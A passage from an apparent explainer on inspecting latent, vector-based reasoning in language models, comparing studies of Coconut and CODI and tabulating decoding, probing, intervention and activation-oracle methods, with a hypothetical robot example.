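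The disagreement may come partly from the tasks. Zhang, Tang and colleagues trained their models on one of the logic datasets where Dilgren and Wiegreffe found latent steps unnecessary. On problems where the steps are necessary, swapping them could have a larger effect. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) reports that shifting latent steps along probe directions improved the performance of models with up to 8 billion parameters, and describes the latent vectors as meaningful and steerable. All of this evidence comes from research models much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

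Most methods for inspecting world models carry over to latent reasoning, with one important exception:

| Method | Use on latent reasoning |
|---|---|
| Decoding | Turn each vector into likely words with the model's own output matrix |
| Probes | Train them on the vectors, with the usual controls |
| Interventions | Swap, steer or remove vectors and measure the answer |
| Translation | Ask an activation oracle about the vectors |
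| Surprise and comparison with events | Only where a vector predicts something observable |

If a language-model robot reasoned in vectors, an inspector might decode its steps into the words "letter", "open" and "bin". The inspector could replace the letter with a napkin and check whether "letter" disappears. The inspector could then put the letter back, insert the vectors recorded with the napkin, and check whether the robot's action changes. If the action stays the same, the words describe something that the robot represented but probably didn't use.

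Coconut and CODI learned from written solutions, which probably led their vectors to correspond to steps that people would write down. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that the same decoding method may not work on a model that learns latent reasoning with less influence from human language. That model's vectors would then be as hard to read as a JEPA's, and the model wouldn't necessarily predict anything that an inspector could compare with the next observation.
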